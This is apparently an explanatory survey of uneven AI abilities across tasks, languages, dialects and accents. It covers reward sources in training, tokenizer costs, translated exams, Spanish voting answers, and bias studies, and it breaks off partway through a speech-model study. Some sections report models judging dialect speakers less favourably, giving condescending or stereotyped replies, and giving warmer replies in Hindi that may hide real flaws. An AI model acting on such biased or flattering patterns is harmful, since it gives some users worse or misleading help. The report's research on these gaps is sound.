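In December 2025, Karpathy argued in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that models "spike" in ability near tasks with automatically checkable answers, because reinforcement learning works most easily there. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which a limited training effort improves some abilities at the expense of others.

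Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested part of this idea. They took Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training, and gave it the same amount of reinforcement learning in each run, varying the 5,000 training prompts and the source of the reward. A checker rewarded only a correct final answer, while a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. The last column shows how often an LLM judge preferred the model's replies in open-ended conversation to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

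| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths prompts, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat without an answer key improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths with a checker, but conversation performance lagged far behind after training on maths. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, still scored only 30.3% on conversation.

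This supports a narrower claim than Karpathy's. Concentrating on checkable tasks produces an uneven model, but mainly because it neglects conversation, and a checker does not seem necessary for the gains in maths. *G3PO* (2026) similarly found that neither kind of reward was consistently better across seven maths benchmarks. However, both studies used small models, and leading developers may train for long enough that an exact check matters more. In Yin and colleagues' maths runs, the checker's advantage was indeed larger on two harder sets of competition problems.

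Models can be weaker on tasks that are hard to check, but Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that they are improving quickly on these tasks too and are only a couple of years behind. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

### What developers choose to work on

If training priorities shape a model's profile, companies with different priorities should produce models with different strengths. The research organisation Epoch AI has data on this from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

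1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the maths and software versions keep D and α fixed and estimate C again from the benchmarks in that field alone. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well at maths as one would expect of a model at 160.

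Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models had scored above their general index on software across most generations, and below it on maths. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that one general dimension accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores across companies. A much weaker second dimension combined strength on computer use and other multi-step tasks with weakness on vision and advanced maths, and the five models highest on it were all Claude models. Epoch attributes this pattern to Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and sees it as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. The second dimension was only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence on its own.

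The maths gap has since narrowed. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index in maths. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. These results show that the old weakness was not built into this kind of model, but because they are raw scores, they do not show whether Claude is now better at maths than its general index would predict. A change in Anthropic's priorities would explain the speed of the improvement, but general progress might too, and outsiders cannot see what went into the training.

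### Images and generalisation

Misreading pictures is a plausible cause of many failures on easy tasks, since it caused most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found a similar split when it placed people and models on the same scales. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, but below human experts on a scale defined mainly by abstract and visual puzzles. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the puzzle scale mixes seeing with reasoning. Giving models the same puzzle as a picture and as an exact description in words could separate the two.

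Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, favours a more general explanation. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that the inconsistency arguably comes from intrinsic limits of networks trained to mimic human language. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Her main example is a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school maths problems. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five were rather small. All the models in the study did substantially worse with such details. Those models are now old, and the best current ones rarely fail on text questions of this kind.

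"Generalises worse" can also be little more than another name for jaggedness. It explains jaggedness only if generalisation is measured separately, for example by how much a model gains from practice. The July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test of this kind that uses a complex board game, and reported that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. Yin and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. Training with a checker on maths prompts that contained almost no programming raised the code score by 24 points.

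### Which explanations researchers have tested

Researchers have tested only the reward explanation and Tsiokos's account of layered skills by changing one factor at a time, and both sets of experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Epoch's comparison fits the idea that developers' priorities shape a model's strengths and weaknesses, but nobody varied those priorities deliberately. For images, researchers know where the errors occur better than they know why. Poorer generalisation fits many of the failures, though the transfer from maths to code counts against any simple version of that explanation. Gans's model also fits the broad pattern, but a proper test would need an independent measure of how well the training data covers each task. Researchers can measure this roughly for languages by counting how much text each contributes.

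## Differences between languages and cultures

About 41% of the pages in a 2026 edition of Common Crawl, the public web archive, are in English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages, including German (6.0%), Spanish (4.7%), Arabic (0.65%), Kinyarwanda (0.003%) and Fijian (0.0001%). Researchers call a language with little digital text low-resource, however many people speak it. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of the pages, because the Philippine web is mostly in English. Icelandic, with about 370,000 speakers, has 0.038%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher for languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya, since language-identification software tends to miss pages in non-Latin scripts.

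### Tokens and what they cost

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common English word is usually a single token, but a word in a script that was rare in the text used to build the list may take many. Burkert and colleagues measured how much more each language costs per character than English:

cost multiplier = (English characters per token) / (characters per token in the other language).

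If a token covers four characters of English but only one of another language, that language's multiplier is 4. Measured multipliers were about 1.1 for European languages close to English and between 2.5 and 4.7 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Google's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, the multiplier was 2.2 for Khmer and 3.4 for Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. With Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers, it reached 10 to 13 for both languages.

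Developers charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can process at once. Khmer text takes more tokens, so someone working in Khmer pays more and can fit less of a document into a request. The size of the difference depends on choices that developers make. Comparing tokens per character overstates the cost of a whole document in Chinese, because a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter.

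### The narrowing gap on translated exams

A shortage of text in one language would matter less if models could use what they had learned in another. Translated exams are a rough test of this. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 multiple-choice questions in 29 languages. DeepSeek-R1, which had the best average, got 79.5% right in English, 75.0% in Swahili and 57.0% in Yoruba. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, got 71.8%, 46.4% and 25.7% in the same three languages. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study scored 59.2% in English and 5.6% in Wolof, a language of Senegal. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so that model presumably often failed to produce a readable answer.

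Those models are now old. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a developer documentation page, gives results for current Claude models on Global-MMLU, an easier exam with four options per question. The table shows each model's score in each language as a percentage of its score in English.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
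| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Haiku 5.5's 87.0% is its Yoruba score as a share of its English score, so if it got 90% of the English questions right, it would get about 78% of the Yoruba ones right. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, while Fable 5.2, the largest, scores 1.5% lower. Cheaper models therefore have larger gaps. A company that tests its product with a large model and then switches to a small one to save money will lose more performance in Yoruba than in English. High token costs make this worse, since they give a company serving Tigrinya speakers more reason to choose a cheaper model.

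The exam's translations vary in quality. Xuan and colleagues criticise Global-MMLU for mixing the work of professional translators, volunteers and Google Translate. But poor translation probably explains little of Haiku 5.5's loss, because Fable 5.2 was given the same Yoruba text and lost far less. A stronger model may, however, be better at inferring the meaning of a badly translated question.

The figures may also slightly overstate the models' performance. Anthropic ran the models at the highest reasoning effort, and reasoning seems to help most in low-resource languages. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, by 11.3 points in Wolof and was level with it in English. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. These were at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but Fable 5.2's whole loss in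 Yoruba is about that size.

### Equal scores with different answers

A model can have the same average score in two languages even though it gets different questions right in each. In October 2025, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad gave four models 433 engineering questions from Iran's national exams, both in the original Persian and in English (*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, 2026).

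| Model | English | Persian | Right only in English | Right only in Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 30 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 48 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 37 | 38 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and for every model except Grok 4, the results were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than 5 points. Yet the models answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. Each language had the correct answer about equally often, so these differences cancelled out in the totals.

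Bad translations do not seem to explain the changed answers. A mistranslated question should cause errors in several models in the same language, but only 5 of the 433 questions changed in the same direction for three or more models. Randomness could explain the changes, because the researchers ran each version only once and a model may also change its answer when it gets the same question twice in the same language. Running each version several times would show how many of the changes come from the language.

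Much of the knowledge these questions require clearly carries over between the two languages. If GPT-5's results in them were unrelated, it would get about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, but this happened on only 14%. Some of that agreement arises because hard questions are hard in any language. Xuan and colleagues cite research in which models processed other languages through English-like internal representations, which would help to explain how models use knowledge from English text to answer questions in Persian. However, engineering is a favourable case because the formulas were identical in both versions, two-fifths of the questions depended on a figure, and the models may have been able to search the web.

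### Translating a sentence out and back

A multiple-choice exam in Yoruba tests whether a model can pick the right answer, which is a small part of knowing the language. Burkert and colleagues built M-GATE to test command of a language more directly, and ran it on 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026.

For the translation task, they prepared 100 English sentences whose meaning is easy to lose. A model translates each sentence into another language. In a separate request, without seeing the original, it then translates its own version back into English. Three LLM judges compare the two English sentences and rate how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. The researchers convert the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1:

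score = (average rating − 1) / 4.

A rating of 3, for a sentence that keeps its core meaning but loses something substantial, becomes 0.5. The judges read only English, so they don't need to know Fijian. On a sample of 300 round trips, their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists, and agreement was as good for low-resource languages as for the others. A known weakness of the method is that an error in the translation from English can cancel an error in the translation back. A low score also doesn't show which of the two translations went wrong.

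On the 50 hardest sentences, the average score over all models was 0.88 for German, 0.87 for French, 0.31 for Guarani and 0.29 for Fijian. Across the 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86. A rise from 0.001% to 0.01% of web pages therefore goes with about the same improvement as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. The correlation was almost the same among Indo-European languages (0.86) and among all the others (0.84), so similarity to English is not the main reason for it.

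Maltese is the clearest exception, scoring about 0.74 with only 0.003% of web pages, the same share as Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings institutional investment and carefully translated documents. If they are right, a modest amount of good parallel text can make up for a large shortage of web text.

Low-resource translation is improving quickly. Over the models' release period, the average score for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. High-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. These figures exclude models released this autumn.

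The meaning that models lose is often implied rather than stated. The strongest models preserved numbers, dates and most idioms well. A more common failure was not preserving who did what, as when "she dismissed his concerns" became "the concerns were dismissed".

### Grammar that models miss

In the second M-GATE task, models judge whether a sentence contains an error. For each language, three linguists wrote sentences and kept those that at least two of five models misjudged. They then selected the hardest, 50 with an error and 50 without. One Finnish example, meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", uses "Thaimaaseen" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan".

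Since a model that always answers "no error" would be right half the time, Burkert and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of errors the model catches and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags. The result is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, caught 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct sentences. In a typical set of 100, that means TP = 39, FN = 11, TN = 29 and FP = 21, so

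MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 ≈ 0.37.

The reported figure of 0.36 is an average over languages. Only one other model, Claude Fable 5, scored above 0.3, and 29 of the 53 models scored zero or below.

These scores are low because the linguists searched for sentences that models get wrong, much as Kelly and colleagues did for their exam of easy questions. On a sample of errors not selected for difficulty, models that score near chance on the main test scored between 0.68 and 0.94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.94. Current models can therefore catch most ordinary mistakes, at least in the languages sampled. On the hard items, models consistently accept wrong sentences more often than they reject correct ones. Many of the items use mistakes that native speakers often make. Such mistakes are common in the training text, so a model that has learned how people write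 will tend to accept them.

### Why exam scores and command of a language come apart

A model may pass a multiple-choice exam in a language it understands only roughly if it already knows the subject from English text, because it only has to choose an answer. Writing a good sentence in that language also requires the right words and endings, which the model can learn only from text in that language or a close relative.

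Results for African languages fit this explanation. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 recognised what a user wants nearly as well in the African languages (84.4%) as in English (87.8%). On translation, it scored 47.3 in the African languages and 73.1 in English.

The exam and M-GATE results differ partly because they cover different languages and models. Yoruba is the weakest language in Anthropic's table, while M-GATE includes several languages with far less text than Yoruba, such as Fijian and Quechua. M-GATE's language averages also include old and small models. The two sets of results are compatible, but a score of 98.5% in Yoruba is no reason to expect that a model will write a good letter in Guarani.

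The African results also show that a model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4.1 had almost the same English average, 80.6 and 81.0, but averaged 43.5 and 67.0 across the African languages. The report came out in October 2026, but its scores come from models from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date. Some of the scoring also looks unreliable. Llama 4 got only 25% on English reading comprehension, while the older and smaller Gemma 2 got over 93%, which suggests a problem with the format of Llama 4's answers.

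Azime and colleagues decide which languages to include in future safety tests based on these results, the amount of web text, the number of speakers and whether a national AI policy exists. They class 15 languages as fully ready (including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba), 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging (including Wolof and Tigrinya). Almost all of Africa's roughly 2,000 other languages need basic support first. "Ready" means that a safety test in the language is feasible, whether or not models are safe or accurate in it.

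### Local rules in two languages

Translated exams use the same questions everywhere, so they leave out much of what people need to know about the place where they live. Models answer poorly in Amharic about Ethiopian culture, but those questions involve both an unfamiliar subject and a low-resource language. A study of American election rules separates the two by testing models on the same rules in English and Spanish.

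In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models, with web search switched on, 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, checked the 900 answers in each language against the official rules.

Even in English, 29% of the answers about local voting were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters an old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Their answer was five business days after the election, but the 2026 rule is five calendar days.

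The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from answers that were correct but left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English. When asked whether one can vote by mail, the models gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish.

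Spanish has more web text than nearly any other language except English, and Claude models lose at most 2% on the translated exam in Spanish. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a slightly older model, lost 14 points in Spanish on the voting questions. Exam questions have one correct option, but voters also need to know the exceptions, which a model can omit without saying anything false.

Skipped searches may explain part of the gap between Spanish and English answers. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. On a separate set of questions built around false claims, about one in six Spanish answers cited no sources, compared with 3% of English answers. That difference would explain some of the gap if it also held for the practical questions.

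De la Fuente and colleagues think better models alone are unlikely to close the gap, because the models mostly left information out rather than getting it wrong. The results partly support this. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in English and had the smallest drop, from 89% to 82%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was a close second in English and fell by more than 20 points. Each model answered each question only once, so GPT-5.5's 7-point drop could be partly chance, but a 16-point drop over 900 answers is too large for chance to explain. The researchers also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than a national sample would give.

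The models rejected false claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) had found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that ten leading chatbots repeated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. The two tests used different questions, so they don't prove that the language gap has closed. The American claims were also well known, and models can draw on many published fact-checks of them.

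### Different values in different languages

Even when the facts are the same, the tone and emphasis of an answer can vary with the language. *Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study by Anthropic, covered 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which people asked Claude for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and arranged them along four scales, including one from warmth to rigour.

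Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, politeness and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

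Hindi and Russian speakers may ask for different things, so the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. These adjustments are still weaker than a paired test, in which Claude would receive the same request in translation. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The Decoder points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the marking, was one of the models studied, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that it marks some languages differently from others.

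It is unclear how much of the variation is a fault. Norms of politeness differ, and a reply that sounds normal in Russian might seem rude in Hindi. But if the warmer Hindi reply also leaves out a serious flaw in a business plan, the Hindi speaker gets worse help. Anthropic does not yet know what causes the variation or how much of it users want. A good next step would be to compare how many real flaws Claude points out in each language, which can be measured separately from tone.

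### The languages people use with AI

Many people write to chatbots in English to avoid using languages that the chatbots handle less well. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024. For each country, they compared the share of users who mostly wrote in English with the share of the population estimated to know English. The share of users was higher in Asia, Oceania and Africa, and generally lower in Europe and the Americas. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

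Daepp and Slaughter also compared how often people used each language with the average score of 15 models in that language on MMLU-ProX. Languages with an average score below about 65% generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and this was true of Arabic. Above that level, use rose with the score.

This pattern is consistent with people switching to English because models serve their own language badly, but the data cannot establish that. People who know English may have been the first to try chatbots. Schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of the countries, especially the poorer ones, and many pupils who speak another language at home study in English. The estimates of how many people know English are also rough.

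Switching to English is not an option for people who don't know the language, and those who know a little may struggle to describe a medical symptom or notice a mistake in the reply. It also leaves developers with fewer conversations in the languages where they most need to find errors. The Copilot data are two years old, and models have become much better at low-resource languages since then. New data from the same countries would show whether people have started to use their own languages more as the models improved.

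## Non-native English, dialects and accents

People who switch to English because chatbots handle it better do not always write it well, and many native speakers use a variety of English that is rare in the training data. Their requests may differ from other people's only in form. A model can serve them worse because it misunderstands them, but it can also understand them and still answer differently because of how they write or sound.

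### Which parts of fluency matter

Manon Reusens and colleagues reported in 2025 that models perform differently on prompts from native and non-native English speakers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to find out which features of non-native English cause this difference, since a writer may spell badly but organise ideas well, or the reverse.

They collected real requests for help with writing from two public archives of chatbot conversations. They then had a language model, Qwen3-32B, translate Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency. The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five dimensions, which come from a 1981 scheme for marking learners' essays:

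- content, meaning relevance and the development of ideas
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use, meaning grammar and sentence construction
- mechanics, meaning spelling, punctuation and capital letters

To build FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English prompts, researchers started with requests in Chinese. For each request, they asked for four English versions with the same level on every dimension and ten with random mixtures of levels. One prompt at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

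Thirty-four open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered the same 5,000 of these prompts. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. The judge saw a good translation of the original request instead of the clumsy prompt, so it assessed whether the reply met the need the user had started with. Zhou and colleagues then fitted the equation

Q = α + β_C C + β_V V + β_L L + β_M M + β_S log₁₀(S) + controls.

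Each prompt was scored for fluency in content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. A one-point rise in one of these scores was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 in the quality of the reply, holding constant the other scores, the model's size and family, and the lengths of the prompt and reply. Content and mechanics were at the upper end of that range. With the other variables held constant, quality was about 0.21 higher for a model ten times as large.

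One point on a single dimension has about the same effect as making the model one and a half to five times larger. But people who write weak English are usually weak in several ways at once. If the four effects range from 0.04 to 0.14, one point on all four together adds between 0.26 and 0.46, more than the gain from a tenfold larger model.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to mirror weak content, organisation and vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an email may get one that is correctly spelled but as poorly organised as the request. The evidence for mirroring is more limited than the evidence on quality because it comes from only three fairly small models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B).

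### Does better grammar make answers worse?

Zhou and colleagues also used those three models to compare pairs of real Chinese requests with similar meanings, translated at different levels of fluency. Requests with better content, vocabulary or mechanics still got better replies. Organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse replies.

It would be odd if users could improve their answers by writing ungrammatically. A likelier explanation is that the five scores overlap too much for the regression to separate them. Statisticians measure this overlap with the variance inflation factor,

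VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of one variable's variation that the other variables predict. In the main analysis, organisation had a VIF above 5, so the other variables predicted more than 80% of it, and the researchers left it out. They kept it in the matched pairs and in the mirroring analysis. When a prompt with good grammar nearly always has good organisation too, the estimate for grammar alone depends on a few unusual prompts and can easily come out with the wrong sign. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fluency matters than evidence about which part of it matters most.

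The size of the effect is also uncertain. On 100 replies, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human raters' scores. Another model scored the fluency of the prompts, and on a set of real learners' essays its scores correlated at only 0.47 with the writers' proficiency levels. Random errors in fluency scores usually make the effect of fluency look smaller than it is. Holding reply length fixed may also hide part of the harm if clumsy prompts get shorter, less detailed replies.

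A loss of meaning in translation would have the opposite effect. The judge marked replies against the full request, so a model could lose points for omitting a detail that the clumsy translation had dropped. People who checked 100 translations rated how well they preserved meaning at 4.13 out of 5, so some details were lost. But they did not find more loss at lower fluency levels.

Qwen3-32B's imitation of poor English may also differ from what Chinese speakers actually write, and speakers of other languages make different mistakes. The experiment covers only the first reply, although users can rephrase and ask again. Zhou and colleagues reasonably answer that this extra effort is itself a burden on the user. More importantly, the largest models they tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models, which may be better at working out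 what a clumsy request means.

### Judging a speaker by dialect

A dialect has its own consistent grammar, so treating it as faulty English is a mistake. Over 30 million people speak African American English, in which "ain't nobody" is a regular way to express a single negation. Linguists have long studied prejudice against dialects with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages, often by the same person, and judge each speaker.

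Matched guise probing applies the idea to language models. Researchers show a model two texts with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in the standard variety, and ask it to describe the author. Because a model gives every possible next word a probability, they can score an adjective x over n pairs of texts as

score(x) = (1/n) Σ log [p(x | dialect text) / p(x | standard text)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the dialect text and 0.2% after the standard text, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. An adjective that is equally likely after both texts scores zero. The prompt never mentions race, so researchers call any bias they find this way covert.

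The best-known result comes from a study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature* in August 2024. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, models asked to describe African Americans chose words such as "brilliant", "intelligent" and "passionate". When the prompt contained African American English, they gave the speakers negative traits, less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions. Developers had presumably trained the models to talk politely about race without changing the models' associations with the dialect.

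The models in the 2024 study rated the label favourably but the speech unfavourably. British people in an earlier study showed nearly the opposite pattern. Queen Mary University of London's *Accent bias exists but people can resist the urge to discriminate* reports that people marked down many working-class and ethnic accents when they saw only a label such as "Cockney", but that those in positions of power could resist the bias.

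Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show similar biases. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study in which every model tested, including GPT-5 and Llama, rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. The problem therefore extends beyond English and beyond dialects associated with race.

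The size of the bias depends on how researchers test for it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote tweets in African American English and Standard American English, either one at a time or together. The bias was larger when the model saw both tweets at once, which is a concern for anyone who uses a model to rank applicants. The side-by-side test may also overstate the bias in ordinary use, because real applicants differ in many ways, while the two tweets differed only in dialect and gave the model no other reason to rate their writers differently.

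Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah about their study of dialect bias in housing. Orji and Abdullah gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly each model associated the speaker, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible". They chose housing partly because telephone experiments in the United States, beginning in the late 1990s, had found that landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income.

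Abdullah says that ordinary tests of a model's outputs will miss this kind of bias because it is in the probabilities, but this is true only of some tests. If "reliable" has a probability of 60% for one speaker and 55% for the other, software that always picks the most likely word will print it for both. But many chatbots choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "reliable" would come up less often for one group, and a tester who repeated the question enough times would notice. A screening tool that turned the probabilities into a score would carry even a small shift into its ranking of tenants.

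Abdullah also argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the sentences mean the same thing, but this does not explain why the dialect matters. A model may associate Nigerian Pidgin with unreliable people, or it may process Pidgin less accurately and respond with vaguer or less favourable words. A comprehension test on the same sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

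The dialect version of a sentence may also sound unnatural or differ slightly in meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this risk by using only examples that annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable. Six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters still tended to continue African American English text in Standard American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were the strongest trigger. Many users may be happy with a reply in standard English, but someone who wants help with story dialogue or a message to a friend would lose the dialect they wrote in.

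The evidence on whether models also understand dialect speakers less well is older. AIhub's *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024) describes tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English. The models understood the eight non-standard varieties less well than the standard ones, and their replies to them were more condescending and contained more stereotypes. Models have improved a lot since then, so the comprehension gap may now be much smaller. The newer dialect studies cannot confirm this, because they measure how models judge speakers or continue their text.

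### Turning speech into text

In the older kind of voice assistant, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech and a language model responds to the transcript. The accent never reaches the language model, so it can affect the answer only through transcription errors. These errors can still do damage. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), companies use transcripts to score job interviews, schools use speech recognition in reading tests, and doctors use it to write clinical notes.

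The effect of a speaker's accent varies greatly between speech recognisers. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers on speech for financial voice assistants and grouped the speakers as Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British. For a version of Qwen3-ASR that processes speech in chunks, the word error rates of the best and worst groups were 9.4 percentage points apart, mainly because it got 22.2% of Scottish speakers' words wrong. For a recogniser from Cohere, the gap was only 1.6 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron had the same error rate for Scottish and southern English speakers, 17.4%, and did worst with the other British accents. A Scottish accent is therefore not inherently hard for software to recognise, and a gap found in one product may not appear in another.

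A model's accuracy can also improve while the gap between accents narrows. Further training reduced one Nemotron model's overall error rate from 18.2% to 16.1% and its accent gap from 2.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

Developers can easily overlook these gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) looked at how the makers of 16 prominent recognisers released since 2021 had tested them on English. Of the 24 benchmark families they used, only 7 took different varieties of English into account, while mainstream American English was always included.

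### When the model hears the voice

Many newer models process speech audio directly instead of transcribing it first. He, Qi and colleagues point out that this preserves information a transcript would discard, such as intonation, and that it creates a risk of biased decisions based on the speaker's identity. Such a model can recognize every word correctly and still respond differently because of the speaker's accent.

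Test results seem to conflict on how much accent affects these models, and much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used spoken multiple-choice exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80% to 82% of the English questions correctly across American, British and Indian accents and both male and female voices. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points in English and 6.75 in Chinese.

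An exam question has one right answer, whoever is asking. The recordings were also synthetic and very clear. For 91% of the English clips, at least one of two speech recognisers produced a perfect transcript. The result is good evidence that a clearly spoken accent does little harm to factual answers, at least in that model, but much weaker evidence about speech on a noisy phone call.

In multiple-choice tests, a speaker's accent affects some models far more than others. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested models with spoken questions about social stereotypes. On questions that combined race and economic status and gave enough information to answer, LLaMA-Omni was right 39% of the time with an American accent and 63% with a British one. Qwen2-Audio scored about 95% with both.

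*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on open-ended tasks, using recordings of 406 non-native speakers of English reading the same paragraph. Each speaker had one of six first languages. The models had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a story for them, or profile them as a shopper, an actor or a job candidate. Another model extracted details such as occupation or budget from the replies.

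To compare the groups, the researchers first average the groups' answer shares. For each group, they add up the differences between its shares and these averages, and halve the sum. They then average the results over the G groups and rescale:

score = 100 × average difference / (1 − 1/G).

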